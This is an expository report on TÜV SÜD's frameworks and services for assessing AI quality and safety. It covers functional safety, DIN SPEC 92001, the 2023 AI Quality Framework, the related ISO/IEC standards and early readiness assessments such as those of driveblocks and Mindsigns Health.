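# TÜV SÜD's frameworks and services for assessing the quality and safety of AI systems

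## TÜV SÜD, safety testing and the first AI quality rules, to 2022

TÜV SÜD is a German company that tests, inspects and certifies products, industrial plants and organisations. TÜV stands for *Technischer Überwachungsverein* (technical inspection association), and several separate companies in Germany carry the name. Since 2018 TÜV SÜD has also worked on ways to assess the quality of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the degree to which an AI system meets specified requirements throughout its life cycle. It began with a method that engineers had developed for machines whose behaviour was fully designed by people. Most of what follows examines how much of that method still applies when a system learns its behaviour from data.

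TÜV SÜD originated in the response to a steam boiler explosion at a brewery in Mannheim in 1865, which killed one man and injured four others. *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015) attributes the explosion to a shortage of water, excessive pressure and poor maintenance. On 6 January 1866, 22 companies in the Baden region founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers (TÜV SÜD, 2016). Inspection was voluntary and followed an English model. It was so successful that the state gave up its own inspections, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*.

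TÜV SÜD, which began as a boiler association, is now a large international business. Its annual report, *Geschäftsbericht 2025*, gives revenue of €3.64 billion for 2025 and a staff of 30,526 at year-end. The company sells testing, product certification, inspection, audits, training and, in some fields, technical consulting. It estimates the world market for such services at about €116 billion and counts the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, among the regulations that offer the industry new opportunities.

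Whoever wants a certificate usually orders and pays for the assessment. For example, TÜV SÜD certified a hip replacement on behalf of its Austrian producer, Falcon Medical, according to the German broadcaster DW. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars object to letting private bodies assess risky AI systems under contract to the systems' providers. TÜV SÜD bases its claim to independence on its ownership. An association holds 74.9% of the shares and a foundation 25.1%, and both have handed their shareholder rights to a separate company that exists only to hold and manage them. This limits outside investors' influence, but a customer who dislikes a result can still give the next contract to another assessor.

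In January 2019, a dam collapsed at a mine owned by Vale in Brumadinho, Brazil, killing some 270 people. A TÜV SÜD subsidiary had attested the dam's stability in a commissioned assessment a few months earlier. A special committee of TÜV SÜD's supervisory board was still dealing with the aftermath in 2025, when it met five times.

### The terms of the trade, with a pressure cooker

EU law treats pressure cookers, like steam boilers, as pressure equipment. Before selling one, the manufacturer has to show that it meets the legal safety requirements, for instance that it releases excess steam safely. A conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Manufacturers can carry out some of these assessments themselves.

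In certification, a third party such as TÜV SÜD examines the cooker and states formally that it meets the requirements. That statement is only as reliable as the certifier is competent, so certifiers need to be checked too. Accreditation is official recognition that a testing or certification body is competent and impartial. In the EU, a single national accreditation body in each country grants it. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German body, DAkkS, but write in their own name, explain that these bodies are non-profit public authorities.

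EU law requires the design of a pressure cooker to be checked by a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated for third-party checks under a particular product law. One company may be accredited for some services and a notified body for others, but each recognition has its own scope, so authority to approve pressure cookers does not include authority to approve AI systems.

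### Functional safety

Early boiler inspectors checked plates, rivets and valves. Modern plants also depend on sensors, electronics and software that must act at the right moment. Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protective functions working correctly. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published between 1998 and 2000 and revised in 2010. Industries have adapted the standard to their own needs, for example as ISO 26262 for cars.

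A gas-fired steam boiler illustrates the method. The engineers first identify hazards. In one of these, the Mannheim case, the water runs low while the burner stays on, the metal overheats and the vessel bursts. They then estimate the risk from the severity of the harm and how often it would occur. Suppose that without protection the water would run low once in ten years and cause an explosion each time. If the tolerable limit is one explosion in 2,000 years, some protective measure has to make explosions 200 times less frequent.

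The engineers therefore assign a safety function, in which a level sensor, a control unit and a fuel valve together shut off the burner when the water falls below a mark. This function may fail no more than one in 200 of the times it is needed, which gives it a safety integrity level (SIL) of 2. Functions in frequent or constant use, such as a vehicle's brakes, have a limit on failures per hour instead.

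| SIL | Rarely used function: probability of failure when needed | Function in frequent or constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

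During verification, engineers check at each design stage that the result meets the requirements of the stage before, for example that the circuit matches its specification. Validation tests whether the finished function serves its purpose. A tester lowers the water level under controlled conditions and checks whether the burner goes out. From then on, the operator monitors the boiler, repeats the test at fixed intervals, records failures and reopens the analysis when the plant changes.

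Failure rates of this kind suit hardware, which wears out at random. A software error instead produces the same fault whenever the same conditions return, so IEC 61508 relies on a disciplined process for software. The standard lists techniques for each integrity level, including traceable requirements, code review and tests of every branch of a program. It lists AI as a technique for correcting faults but recommends against using it at levels 2 to 4.

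### Why machine learning strains the method

The boiler's sensor delivers one number, and an engineer can state what the valve should do for every value. Nobody can do the same for a camera system that reads traffic signs. Even a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^2466 forms. Nearly all of them are noise, but nobody can define exactly which ones a real road will produce. *Focus area IV*, from the Ingolstadt technical university THI, says that specifications for whole vehicles are often incomplete too, because no author can foresee every traffic situation. For this reason, ISO 21448, a standard for the safety of automated vehicles, requires risk analysis to continue while the vehicles are in operation.

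A test also needs a correct answer to compare the output with. When snow covers half a sign or a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb, people have to judge case by case what the correct output would be, and they may disagree. The problem is harder in medicine, where Schmitz, Akila and colleagues, in *The why and how of trustworthy AI*, a 2022 article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, give the signs of disease in medical data as an example of something people do not fully understand.

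Machine learning also differs from conventional software in where its behaviour comes from. Programmers write a training procedure, which extracts patterns from data and stores them as numbers in a model. No line of code corresponds to "stop sign", so reviewers have little to examine in a code review, one of the main methods IEC 61508 relies on. Schmitz and colleagues compared this with construction, where engineers can prove by calculation that a building will stand. They judged that equivalent proofs for machine learning models were not yet advanced enough for practical applications. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) similarly concluded that broad guarantees of correct behaviour were not yet feasible for neural networks, the most common type of model. Several of the researchers worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

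Finally, a model can get worse after release even if nobody changes it, for example when cities put up new signs, a supplier changes the camera, or a winter is harsher than those in the training data. Engineers call this drift. Some systems also keep learning in operation, so the product in use is no longer exactly the one that passed the test.

A test long enough to make up for all this would have to run for millions of hours. If dangerous failures occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million hours, the test must be long enough that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a failure. Setting e^(−T/1,000,000) equal to 0.05 gives T = 1,000,000 × ln 20, or about three million hours. That is about 342 years for a single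 unit, or just under three and a half years for a hundred identical units tested at the same time. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the required test time rises to about 4.7 million hours. One failure per million hours is the least demanding rate that counts as level 2. For the least demanding rate at level 4, a test without failures would take about 300 million hours.

The calculation also assumes that the test contains the same mix of situations as real use, that the testers notice every dangerous failure, and that the system does not change. Machine learning makes all of these assumptions harder to meet. Drift changes the failure rate. A hundred copies of one model share its blind spots, so they may all fail in the same conditions, such as fog at a particular junction. Failures can pass unnoticed where the right answer is uncertain. Strictly speaking, testing must also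 start again from zero after every retraining.

### A driving licence for algorithms

In March 2018, TÜV SÜD announced Genesis, a joint project with DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, to certify AI for self-driving cars. TÜV SÜD's experts estimated that each fully automated driving function had to cope with 100 million possible traffic situations (Billington, 2018, *TÜV SÜD and DFKI partner to develop certification for self-driving AI*). Manufacturers would upload their data and AI modules to a common platform, and modules that passed the tests would receive a TÜV SÜD certificate for functional safety. The partners compared the procedure to the theory part of a driving test and wanted to add a practical test later.

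Houssem Abdellatif, then head of autonomous driving at TÜV SÜD, said in Electronic Specifier's *Exploring the behaviours of AI systems in autonomous driving* that "as yet we know very little about exactly how AI systems learn." He wanted to know why a vehicle brakes, as well as whether it does.

The technical idea came largely from DFKI. Critical scenes are too rare and too varied for test drives to collect, so the researchers planned to generate them. DFKI's *"TÜV" certification for Autonomous Cars* describes modelling how a pedestrian who wants to catch a bus behaves, deriving the pedestrian's movement from that behaviour, and then computing what a car's front radar would register. Simulation can produce any number of rare scenes, but good results on them apply to real roads only to the extent that the simulation resembles those roads.

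The name and the aim passed to openGENESIS, a working group at the Eclipse Foundation, an organisation for open-source software. In *openGENESIS*, Eicher, writing as a functional safety expert at TÜV SÜD, lists the founding members as DFKI, TÜV SÜD and the companies iMotion and Incenda AI. According to the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse openGENESIS Working Group Charter*, the group was to develop methods, tools and metrics for checking AI and to help extend functional safety to cover it. After an attempt to restart the group failed, the Eclipse Foundation terminated it and archived its materials.

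### DIN SPEC 92001

Work on written rules had a more lasting effect. DIN, the German Institute for Standardization, published the first part of DIN SPEC 92001 in April 2019. A DIN SPEC is less formal than a full standard. A temporary consortium writes it, DIN makes sure it does not conflict with existing standards, and it can later become the basis for a full standard. The DIN SPEC 92001 consortium took eight months to complete Part 1.

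Part 1 is a "quality metamodel", a structure into which specific requirements can later fit. It covers the AI module, the part of a larger software system that contains the AI. The contents list of DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) divides the subject into environment, platform, data and model, and adds a life cycle and a risk evaluation. The life cycle draws on ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard for software processes, and runs from the first concept through development to use and operation. It ties some requirements to particular phases. For example, developers have to deal with bias during conception and development, before the module is in use.

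The model has three "quality pillars": functionality and performance, robustness, and comprehensibility. Robustness is an AI system's ability to keep performing acceptably when inputs or conditions change. The requirements apply more strictly to high-risk modules, which are those with safety, security, privacy or ethical relevance. According to DIN's *Ensuring AI quality*, the makers of these modules may not deviate from the requirements, or must justify any deviation. The model has two risk classes instead of the four levels in IEC 61508, but it covers harms that functional safety leaves out, such as discrimination. It predates the EU AI Act, which defines its high-risk category differently.

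Part 2 followed in December 2020, after 18 months of work. The consortium had announced it as a general volume of quality requirements, but the published text covers only robustness. According to DIN's *Robust AI*, the specification distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs an attacker has designed to make the system fail, from corruption robustness, which concerns disturbances that arise on their own, such as a noisy signal or poor data. For both, the user of the specification first sets the scope and criteria, then analyses the threats and their impact, measures robustness by experiment, and reduces any risk that is still too high. The tests may use digital data, simulation or the physical world. The specification contains 53 technical requirements, ranked by priority.

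The order of steps is similar to that in IEC 61508. The contents list in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also has an entry on distributional shift, the statistical side of drift. The specification gives developers a procedure for finding weaknesses, but it cannot remove the uncertainty about inputs that nobody thought to test.

Part 3, on explainability, completed the series in August 2023, after the period this section covers. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes it as a guide to suitable methods and expressly not as a requirements specification, so an assessor could hardly use it to pass or fail a product. Part 3 traces the opacity of AI systems to users who lack technical knowledge, makers who conceal how a system works, and the complexity of the system. It also discusses how faithful an explanation is to the model, how stable it is, and whether it suits the person who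 receives it.

TÜV SÜD took part in the first two parts of DIN SPEC 92001 through a subsidiary, TÜV Süd Auto Service GmbH. DIN's case study *Ensuring AI quality* and its counterpart on Part 2 both list the subsidiary as a participant, alongside DFKI, Bosch, Microsoft's German company and the Berlin start-up neurocat, whose managing director initiated the work. The two lists are almost identical and do not show what each participant contributed. TÜV SÜD's involvement in Part 3 is unclear, because the publication entry for Olschewski, Bluhm and colleagues (2023), *DIN SPEC 92001-3 Artificial Intelligence-Life Cycle Processes and Quality Requirements-Part 3*, lists 24 authors without their employers.

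### Training courses and the question of data

TÜV SÜD's first AI quality product for a general market was a two-day course on quality management for AI applications, which it announced in September 2021 after first sessions with companies in Asia and Europe (TÜV SÜD, 2021). Martin Saerbeck, chief technology officer of its digital service in Singapore, saw two groups of customers: established companies that were building AI into products without being experts in it and had trouble with dependability, and AI start-ups that had the ideas but did not know the legal requirements or the standards.

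The course covered data management, robustness, safety and security, testing, and the life cycle and quality assurance of AI applications, along with typical sources of error and the state of regulation. Much of this overlaps with DIN SPEC 92001. Participants received a certificate of attendance that listed the course content. It did not certify their companies or any AI system.

TÜV SÜD went further in *Even smart systems need to be controlled*, an article for its 2022 annual report. The company apparently wrote it in 2023, since it mentions the excitement over ChatGPT "earlier this year". The article argues that data quality "must be an aspect for certification" because the quality of a trained model depends heavily on its training data. Data quality here means how fit data are for training, testing or running an AI system, for example how complete, accurate and representative they are.

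The demand follows from how such systems are developed. An inspector can read the specification and program that determine what a boiler control will do. A trained model's behaviour also depends on its training data, so an inspector who sees only the finished software misses much of what shaped it. TÜV SÜD expected future checks to cover whether training data met defined requirements and whether the whole development process followed the rules. It did not yet specify how complete or representative the data would have to be, and it said that testing and certification procedures for learning systems still had to be developed.

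## The AI Quality Framework of 2023 and the standards it draws on

In 2023 TÜV SÜD combined its criteria for AI in one scheme, the AI Quality Framework. Its six groups of criteria apply across two life cycles, one for the AI system and one for its data. TÜV SÜD announced a white paper on the framework on 31 October 2023. *Key Steps towards Trustworthy AI with AI Quality Assurance* (Coution, 2023) gives the questions, example characteristics and rating scales. It is a set of slides that Philippe Coution, a senior consultant at TÜV SÜD, presented at a security conference two weeks before the announcement. Information on the framework's origin and use comes from the company's press releases and articles.

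### Six groups of criteria

Each group starts from a question about the AI system, which TÜV SÜD breaks down into characteristics.

| Group | Question | Published examples | Number of characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Could the system directly or indirectly harm anyone or anything? | Predictability, testability, traceability | 14 |
| Security | Does it increase cybersecurity risks? | Confidentiality, authenticity, recoverability | 9 |
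| Legal | Do the system and its use comply with regulations? | Obligations, governance, auditability | 10 |
| Ethics | Does it violate accepted ethical principles for the people it affects? | Transparency, non-discrimination, accountability | 8 |
| Performance | Is it fit for use, and does anyone make unfounded claims about it? | Suitability, efficiency, reliability | 7 |
| Sustainability | Did its developers and operators consider the environment? | Resource footprint, proportionality, reusability | 16 |

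The numbers add up to 64. *Mastering AI quality for successful adoption of AI in manufacturing*, a January 2024 article by Triantafyllidis and Hauser, one of whom was the head of TÜV SÜD's digital service, also gives the total as over 60. Coution's slides name 24 of the 64, with all nine in security and three in each of five other groups. Accountability appears under both security and ethics, and reliability under both security and performance.

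Security is also the only group with published definitions. Authenticity means that "an entity is what it claims to be", and recoverability is the ability to recreate an earlier state. For a system that reads traffic signs, authenticity could mean that the model in the car is the one the supplier released, and recoverability could mean that the operator can restore the previous version after a bad update. The other characteristics in the group are integrity, availability, non-repudiation (nobody can deny a claim), repeatability, accountability, reliability and confidentiality.

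None of the nine definitions is specific to machine learning, and five match ISO/IEC 27000, the general vocabulary of information security, almost word for word. For example, a sticker that makes a model misread a stop sign exposes no secret and alters no stored data, so an assessor would probably have to treat it as a reliability problem. Triantafyllidis and Hauser include AI-specific threats in the security group, but the published definitions do not show where those threats fit.

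### Sources of risk and how TÜV SÜD ranks them

TÜV SÜD looks for risk in four areas: technology, data, organisation and AI model processes. Its *Towards a comprehensive and agnostic approach to AI quality* (2023) gives examples of shortcomings, including poor training data, poor calibration, neglect of the data life cycle and too few defined roles for managing the system. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Besides having too few training images of snow, the sign reader might have problems that better training data would not solve, such as a camera that performs badly at night, nobody with the authority to withdraw it, or a supplier who releases retrained versions without repeating the tests.

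The assessor uses guiding questions to rate each characteristic on likelihood, severity and scope. Likelihood has five levels, from "rare" to "often", and severity has five, from "none/minor" to "critical". Scope describes who or what a failure would affect, from a single component through different kinds of users to the company and outsiders. The three ratings together give a risk rank from negligible to very high.

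The slides show asterisks between the scales, which suggests multiplication, but the steps have no numbers. If likelihood and severity both ran from 1 to 5, a minor fault that happens often and a critical fault that happens rarely would both score 5 for the same scope. Functional safety avoids this ambiguity by using actual frequencies, such as low water once in ten years in the boiler example. On TÜV SÜD's published scale, one assessor could call once in ten years "rare" and another "unlikely", and engineers couldn't work out from either rating how good the protection has to be.

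The slides and the 2023 press releases also give no numerical pass thresholds, such as a minimum accuracy or a maximum error rate under disturbance, and no rule for combining the six groups. In the readiness assessment, TÜV SÜD places organisations in bands according to how far they have followed the relevant rules, but the published descriptions do not define the boundaries between bands.

### The ISO/IEC standards behind the criteria

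TÜV SÜD states that the framework builds on "current and upcoming standards and regulations", business requirements and industry practice. The 2023 slides and press releases do not name any individual ISO/IEC standard as the basis for a criterion. The matches described here between criteria and standards are therefore inferences from the standards' subjects and vocabulary, except where TÜV SÜD states a link.

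The standards come from SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC. About half of them were still drafts when TÜV SÜD announced its white paper. TÜV SÜD could have worked from those drafts, because one of its managers took part in SC 42.

| ISO/IEC document | Subject | First published | Out by 31 October 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 24029-1 and 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks | 2021 and 2023 | Yes |
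| 12792 | Transparency of AI systems | 2025 | No |
| 5259, Parts 1 to 5 | Data quality for machine learning | 2024 and 2025 | No |
| 5338 | Life cycle of AI systems | December 2023 | No |
| 8183 | Life cycle of data | 2023 | Yes |
| 25059 | Quality model for AI systems | 2023 | Yes |
| 23894 | AI risk management | 2023 | Yes |
| 42001 | AI management systems | December 2023 | No |

TÜV SÜD lists robustness among the characteristics whose relevance depends on the use case. For the sign reader, an assessor would want a list of disturbances (such as rain, glare and a dirty lens), the error rate under each, and the point at which the car must stop relying on the sign reader's output.

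ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 distinguishes statistical, empirical and formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Statistical methods measure performance on many test inputs, empirical methods use trials and expert judgement, and formal methods prove a property mathematically. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers formal methods.

If each pixel in a 32-by-32 grey image of a stop sign can become up to two shades lighter or darker, it has five possible values. That gives 5^1024, or roughly 10^716, possible images, which is too many to test individually. A formal method instead calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network could produce for these images. If the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for every other sign, the network classifies all the images correctly. If the ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the calculated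 ranges may be wider than the true ones.

Such a proof holds for one image and one kind of disturbance. It does not cover snow on half the sign, which changes many pixels by far more than two shades. TÜV SÜD's framework documents do not specify which of the three kinds of method an assessor should use.

**Transparency** is in TÜV SÜD's ethics group of characteristics. A system is transparent if the people who use it, check it or are affected by it can get suitable information about it. A driver needs to know that the sign reader is unreliable in snow, the car maker needs error rates for each type of sign, and an assessor needs to know where the training images came from. An assessor would check whether the available documents meet each audience's needs.

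ISO/IEC 12792 provides a common list of information that may be relevant, grouped by the system's context, the system as a whole, the model and the datasets. Assessors can use it to spot missing information. The amount of detail needed depends on the audience and any applicable law.

TÜV SÜD had already argued that certification must cover data quality, and ISO/IEC 5259 gives that demand more structure. Part 1 explains the terms, Part 2 defines measures, Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and Parts 4 and 5 cover processes and governance. DIN lists Part 3 as a current German standard, in a version based on the 2025 European edition.

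If a developer has 10,000 images of traffic signs and 9,800 are labelled, the labels are 98% complete. But if all the photographs were taken in summer, the collection doesn't represent a German winter. An assessor would therefore examine which measures the developer chose, what targets it set, what it measured and what it did about shortfalls. According to the iTeh standards catalogue, the scope of Part 3 excludes detailed processes, methods and metrics. An organisation can adapt the standard to almost any use, but has to justify its own limits.

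ISO/IEC 5338 adapts established life-cycle standards for systems and software to AI, and adds processes such as data engineering and continuous validation. ISO/IEC 8183 covers the data life cycle, from the first idea through planning, acquisition, preparation and use to decommissioning. An assessor could pick one released model and check which data trained it, which tests it passed, who approved it and who monitors it for drift.

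The data and model life cycles need separate attention because they do not begin and end together. A developer may train five models on one set of images. If 500 of those images later turn out to be mislabeled, correcting the dataset does not correct the models. The developer needs records that link each model to its data, and a rule for deciding when to retrain.

### Quality, risk and management

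ISO/IEC 25059 provides a general quality model that builds on the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, a software standard whose eight characteristics include functional suitability, reliability, security and maintainability. ISO/IEC 25059 adds characteristics that matter more for AI, such as robustness, transparency, user controllability and intervenability, which is an operator's ability to step in and prevent harm.

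The vocabulary overlaps heavily with TÜV SÜD's. TÜV SÜD's nine security characteristics include all five from the security part of the 2011 software model: confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation, accountability and authenticity. But the software model places testability and reusability under maintainability, while TÜV SÜD places them under safety and sustainability. ISO/IEC 25059 also has no separate legal or sustainability group. In October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) resolved to change the standard's title.

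ISO/IEC 23894 applies general risk management to AI. Organisations identify risks, analyse and evaluate them, treat those that are too high, and keep monitoring. TÜV SÜD's risk profiling resembles the first of these steps. The standard offers guidance rather than requirements, so an organisation cannot be certified to it in the usual sense.

Organisations can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and a process for correcting failures. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* reports that Singapore has adopted the standard nationally and set up an accreditation programme for it. The standard applies to the organisation and sets no minimum accuracy for a product. A company could follow the required procedures and still build a system that reads signs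 poorly in fog, although the procedures should make it more likely that someone notices the problem.

### How the framework differs from safety engineering

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains why IEC 61508 recommends against AI at safety integrity level 2 and above. AI can make it harder to ensure that software meets its specification, is free from design faults, is simple, behaves predictably and can be tested. These properties include two of TÜV SÜD's three published safety characteristics, predictability and testability. The third, traceability, is routinely required of safety software. TÜV SÜD does not say that it took the three characteristics from IEC 61508, but they are the properties a safety engineer would first find lacking in a trained model.

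The safety community has since looked for ways to allow AI under certain conditions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it provides information rather than binding requirements. One of its annexes applies the software part of IEC 61508 to AI, and another maps the AI life cycle of ISO/IEC 5338 onto the safety life cycle.

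TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. For Class II, additional methods can fill the gaps in those standards, but no known set of methods does so for Class III. Engineers can more easily show that a model meets safety requirements when a well-understood scientific relationship links its inputs and outputs, which is not the case for a model that interprets signs in photographs.

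A second scale describes how the AI can affect a safety function.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can take decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system without taking such decisions, for example in diagnosis |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety-related system whose resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety-related system whose resulting function cannot decide automatically |
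| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour |

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system at level D. The AI predicts how hydrogen will spread, which helps operators understand the danger better, while an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional safety logic provides the protection. At this level, engineers can use the AI with existing risk reduction measures, whatever its technology class. The classification holds only while the shutdown system is independent and the AI cannot delay or block it.

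TÜV SÜD's published framework has no equivalent of these two scales. Its assessor does rate severity and scope, which should place an AI that controls brakes above one that sorts photographs, but the framework documents do not require a different kind of evidence for the braking system. TR 5469 does not cover much that TÜV SÜD examines, such as non-discrimination and environmental footprint. The two would work best together, with TR 5469 applied to any function on which someone's safety depends and TÜV SÜD's wider framework applied to the rest.

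Functional safety also involves setting requirements for a machine's parts based on those for the whole machine. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how this works under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Engineers derive safety requirements for the vehicle function, assign some of them to the AI system, and revise both if the AI cannot meet them. An assessor can then judge whether the AI is good enough for its role in that particular vehicle. TÜV SÜD's slides show no comparable way to turn a risk rank into a measurable requirement.

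Some of the missing numbers could come from tests. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures such as the rate of unsafe actions and the ability to interrupt a system as evidence for a safety analysis. A measured rate still has to be compared with a tolerable limit, which depends on the hazard.

SC 42 is preparing the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, to succeed TR 5469. According to DIN, Part 1 will contain requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI as a development tool. Engineers are meant to use it alongside existing functional safety standards. The series was still in development in spring 2026. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3, which will contain examples, closed on 11 April. DIN published TR 5469 as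 a German document in July 2025.

### The partnership with IEEE

TÜV SÜD names the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), the standards body of an international engineers' organisation, as its source for ethics. In 2023 the two formed a partnership to cooperate on AI standards, training and certification. TÜV SÜD said it had already integrated IEEE SA's AI ethics standard into its services. IEEE SA contributed the IEEE 7000 series of standards and CertifAIEd, a certification programme for the ethics of AI systems.

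CertifAIEd has criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The first three correspond closely to TÜV SÜD's published examples under ethics. The programme adds ethical requirements against which an assessor can certify a system, whereas TÜV SÜD's slides list only the names of characteristics. CertifAIEd does not cover the other five groups, so its certificate would not show, for example, that the sign reader works in rain.

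Andreas Hauser, then head of TÜV SÜD's digital service, said that the EU AI Act, which was still a draft, referred to the requirements in the TÜV SÜD and IEEE framework. The final text names neither organisation, so his statement is true only in the sense that the law covers many of the same subjects.

In November 2023 TÜV SÜD (2023) announced that its experts were the first authorised lead assessors under CertifAIEd and would guide organisations through the programme as both trainers and assessors. The announcement does not describe using separate staff for the two tasks. Separate staff would make the assessment more credible, because an assessor who had trained a system's developers would partly be judging the results of that training.

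### TÜV SÜD staff in the ISO/IEC committees

Martin Saerbeck, of TÜV SÜD's digital service, has the best-documented role in the company's work on the ISO/IEC standards. SEMI's *Martin Saerbeck*, a conference biography, describes him as an editor in SC 42. An editor drafts a standard and incorporates other experts' comments, and the national standards bodies vote on the result. *Speaker Details*, from another event, also lists contributions to IEEE SA and to JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards.

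Neither biography names the standard Saerbeck edited. The programme in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* lists him as presenting ISO/IEC 5259-3, the part on data quality management. It identifies other speakers as editors of 5259-1 and 5338, but does not identify him as the editor of 5259-3. Since he presented 5259-3, he probably contributed substantially to it. The topic also fits TÜV SÜD's early emphasis on data.

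Companies with a commercial interest in a standard often help to write it. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, Arnault Ioualalen, the editor of the ISO/IEC 24029 series, heads Numalis, a French company that makes software for validating robustness. Such people know the practical problems, and their employers can profit from the standard's requirements. TÜV SÜD is in the same position because it sells training and assessments in the field that its staff help to standardise.

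## The framework applied to real systems, 2023 and 2024

In October 2023 TÜV SÜD offered training, a readiness assessment and a fuller assessment, all based on the AI Quality Framework. The readiness assessment covers the risks of one AI use case and the organisation's ability to manage them.

TÜV SÜD had expanded its training from the two-day course of 2021 to include e-learning, live online classes and an AI Quality Certification Program for AI practitioners, AI experts and AI quality managers. Four courses were available by the end of October. Participants learned to decide how much a characteristic such as robustness matters in their own use case, and which standards and laws apply to it. Unlike the 2021 course, the programme certified participants' skills, but it did not certify their employers or any AI system.

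TÜV SÜD called the fuller service a "full assessment" in one text and an "AI Quality Guided Assessment" in another, probably meaning the same thing. It clearly distinguished the two assessments when it announced its partnership with IEEE SA. A readiness check showed a company how far it already complied with regulations and where it had work to do. The guided assessment added a risk assessment tailored to the customer, with a quantitative and qualitative analysis of all six groups of criteria. But the readiness assessment TÜV SÜD described on 31 October also included a risk profile, so the two services overlapped. Neither description makes clear whether the assessors ran their own tests on the customer's model.

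### The readiness assessment, step by step

An assessment starts with choosing a use case, because a model that is harmless in one use can be dangerous in another. For example, a camera model that counts boxes in a warehouse needs a different review if it also steers a forklift.

The assessors then profile the risks of that use case by rating each characteristic on likelihood, severity and scope. Coution's slides contain a complete set of ratings for driveblocks, a start-up whose software lets heavy vehicles navigate places such as container terminals and mines without high-definition maps. The software detects lanes, objects and drivable space.

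| Group | Negligible | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Security | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Legal | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Ethics | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sustainability | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All groups | 25 | 19 | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Three of the four high risks concern safety, as one would expect of software for heavy vehicles. The slides do not name the four characteristics, so readers cannot tell whether the problems were, for example, unpredictable behaviour or a lack of tests. The slides also do not show what driveblocks did about the risks.

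The totals also depend on how TÜV SÜD divided up its criteria. A quarter of all characteristics fall under sustainability, and for this vehicle software every one of those carries a negligible risk. The share of characteristics with a medium or high risk is 31% across all groups and 42% without sustainability.

After the risk profile, the assessors review the organisation's AI governance, its competence in AI technology, and how it manages model and data processes throughout the life cycle, according to TÜV SÜD. At a company like driveblocks, they might ask who can stop the release of a new version, whether that person understands the test results, and which recordings went into the training data.

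The assessors then assign the bands, note where the organisation can improve, and put the results in a report. The organisation may show the report to outsiders or use it to decide what to fix first.

The report describes risk and maturity but does not certify the product. An organisation can complete the assessment with high risks still open, as the driveblocks profile shows, so a buyer learns little from hearing that a supplier has completed it unless they also see the report.

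### Mindsigns Health and two other early cases

On 31 October 2023, TÜV SÜD announced that Mindsigns Health was the first company to complete the readiness assessment. Mindsigns Health analyses EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) and monitors mental health. Its chief executive, Michel Birnbaum, called the early work on AI quality a strategic move and a major factor in business success. TÜV SÜD said its report enabled the company to identify and set up adequate quality processes, which suggests some of those processes were missing or incomplete.

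The announcement gives no risk ratings, bands or list of shortcomings, and refers readers to the white paper for details. Coution's slides, from two weeks earlier, describe an unnamed healthcare start-up, probably Mindsigns Health, with an AI product for diagnosing mental health. They list its starting problem as limited understanding of how to control AI and meet ethical requirements, and the outcome as a company that "demonstrates quality commitment". Neither the announcement nor the slides include how many ill patients the product misses or how many healthy people it flags, which doctors would want to know.

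TÜV SÜD also assessed its own AI system for finding defects in building facades. The company had been unsure how robust the system was and how well it complied with data privacy rules. The slides report "high accuracy" after the assessment but give no figure. Because TÜV SÜD both developed and assessed the system, the case was useful practice in applying the method but gives outsiders little reason to trust the result.

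### Five use cases in manufacturing

The World Economic Forum worked with TÜV SÜD to apply the readiness assessment to five AI use cases in manufacturing. Triantafyllidis and Hauser published the combined results in January 2024 without naming the companies or describing their systems.

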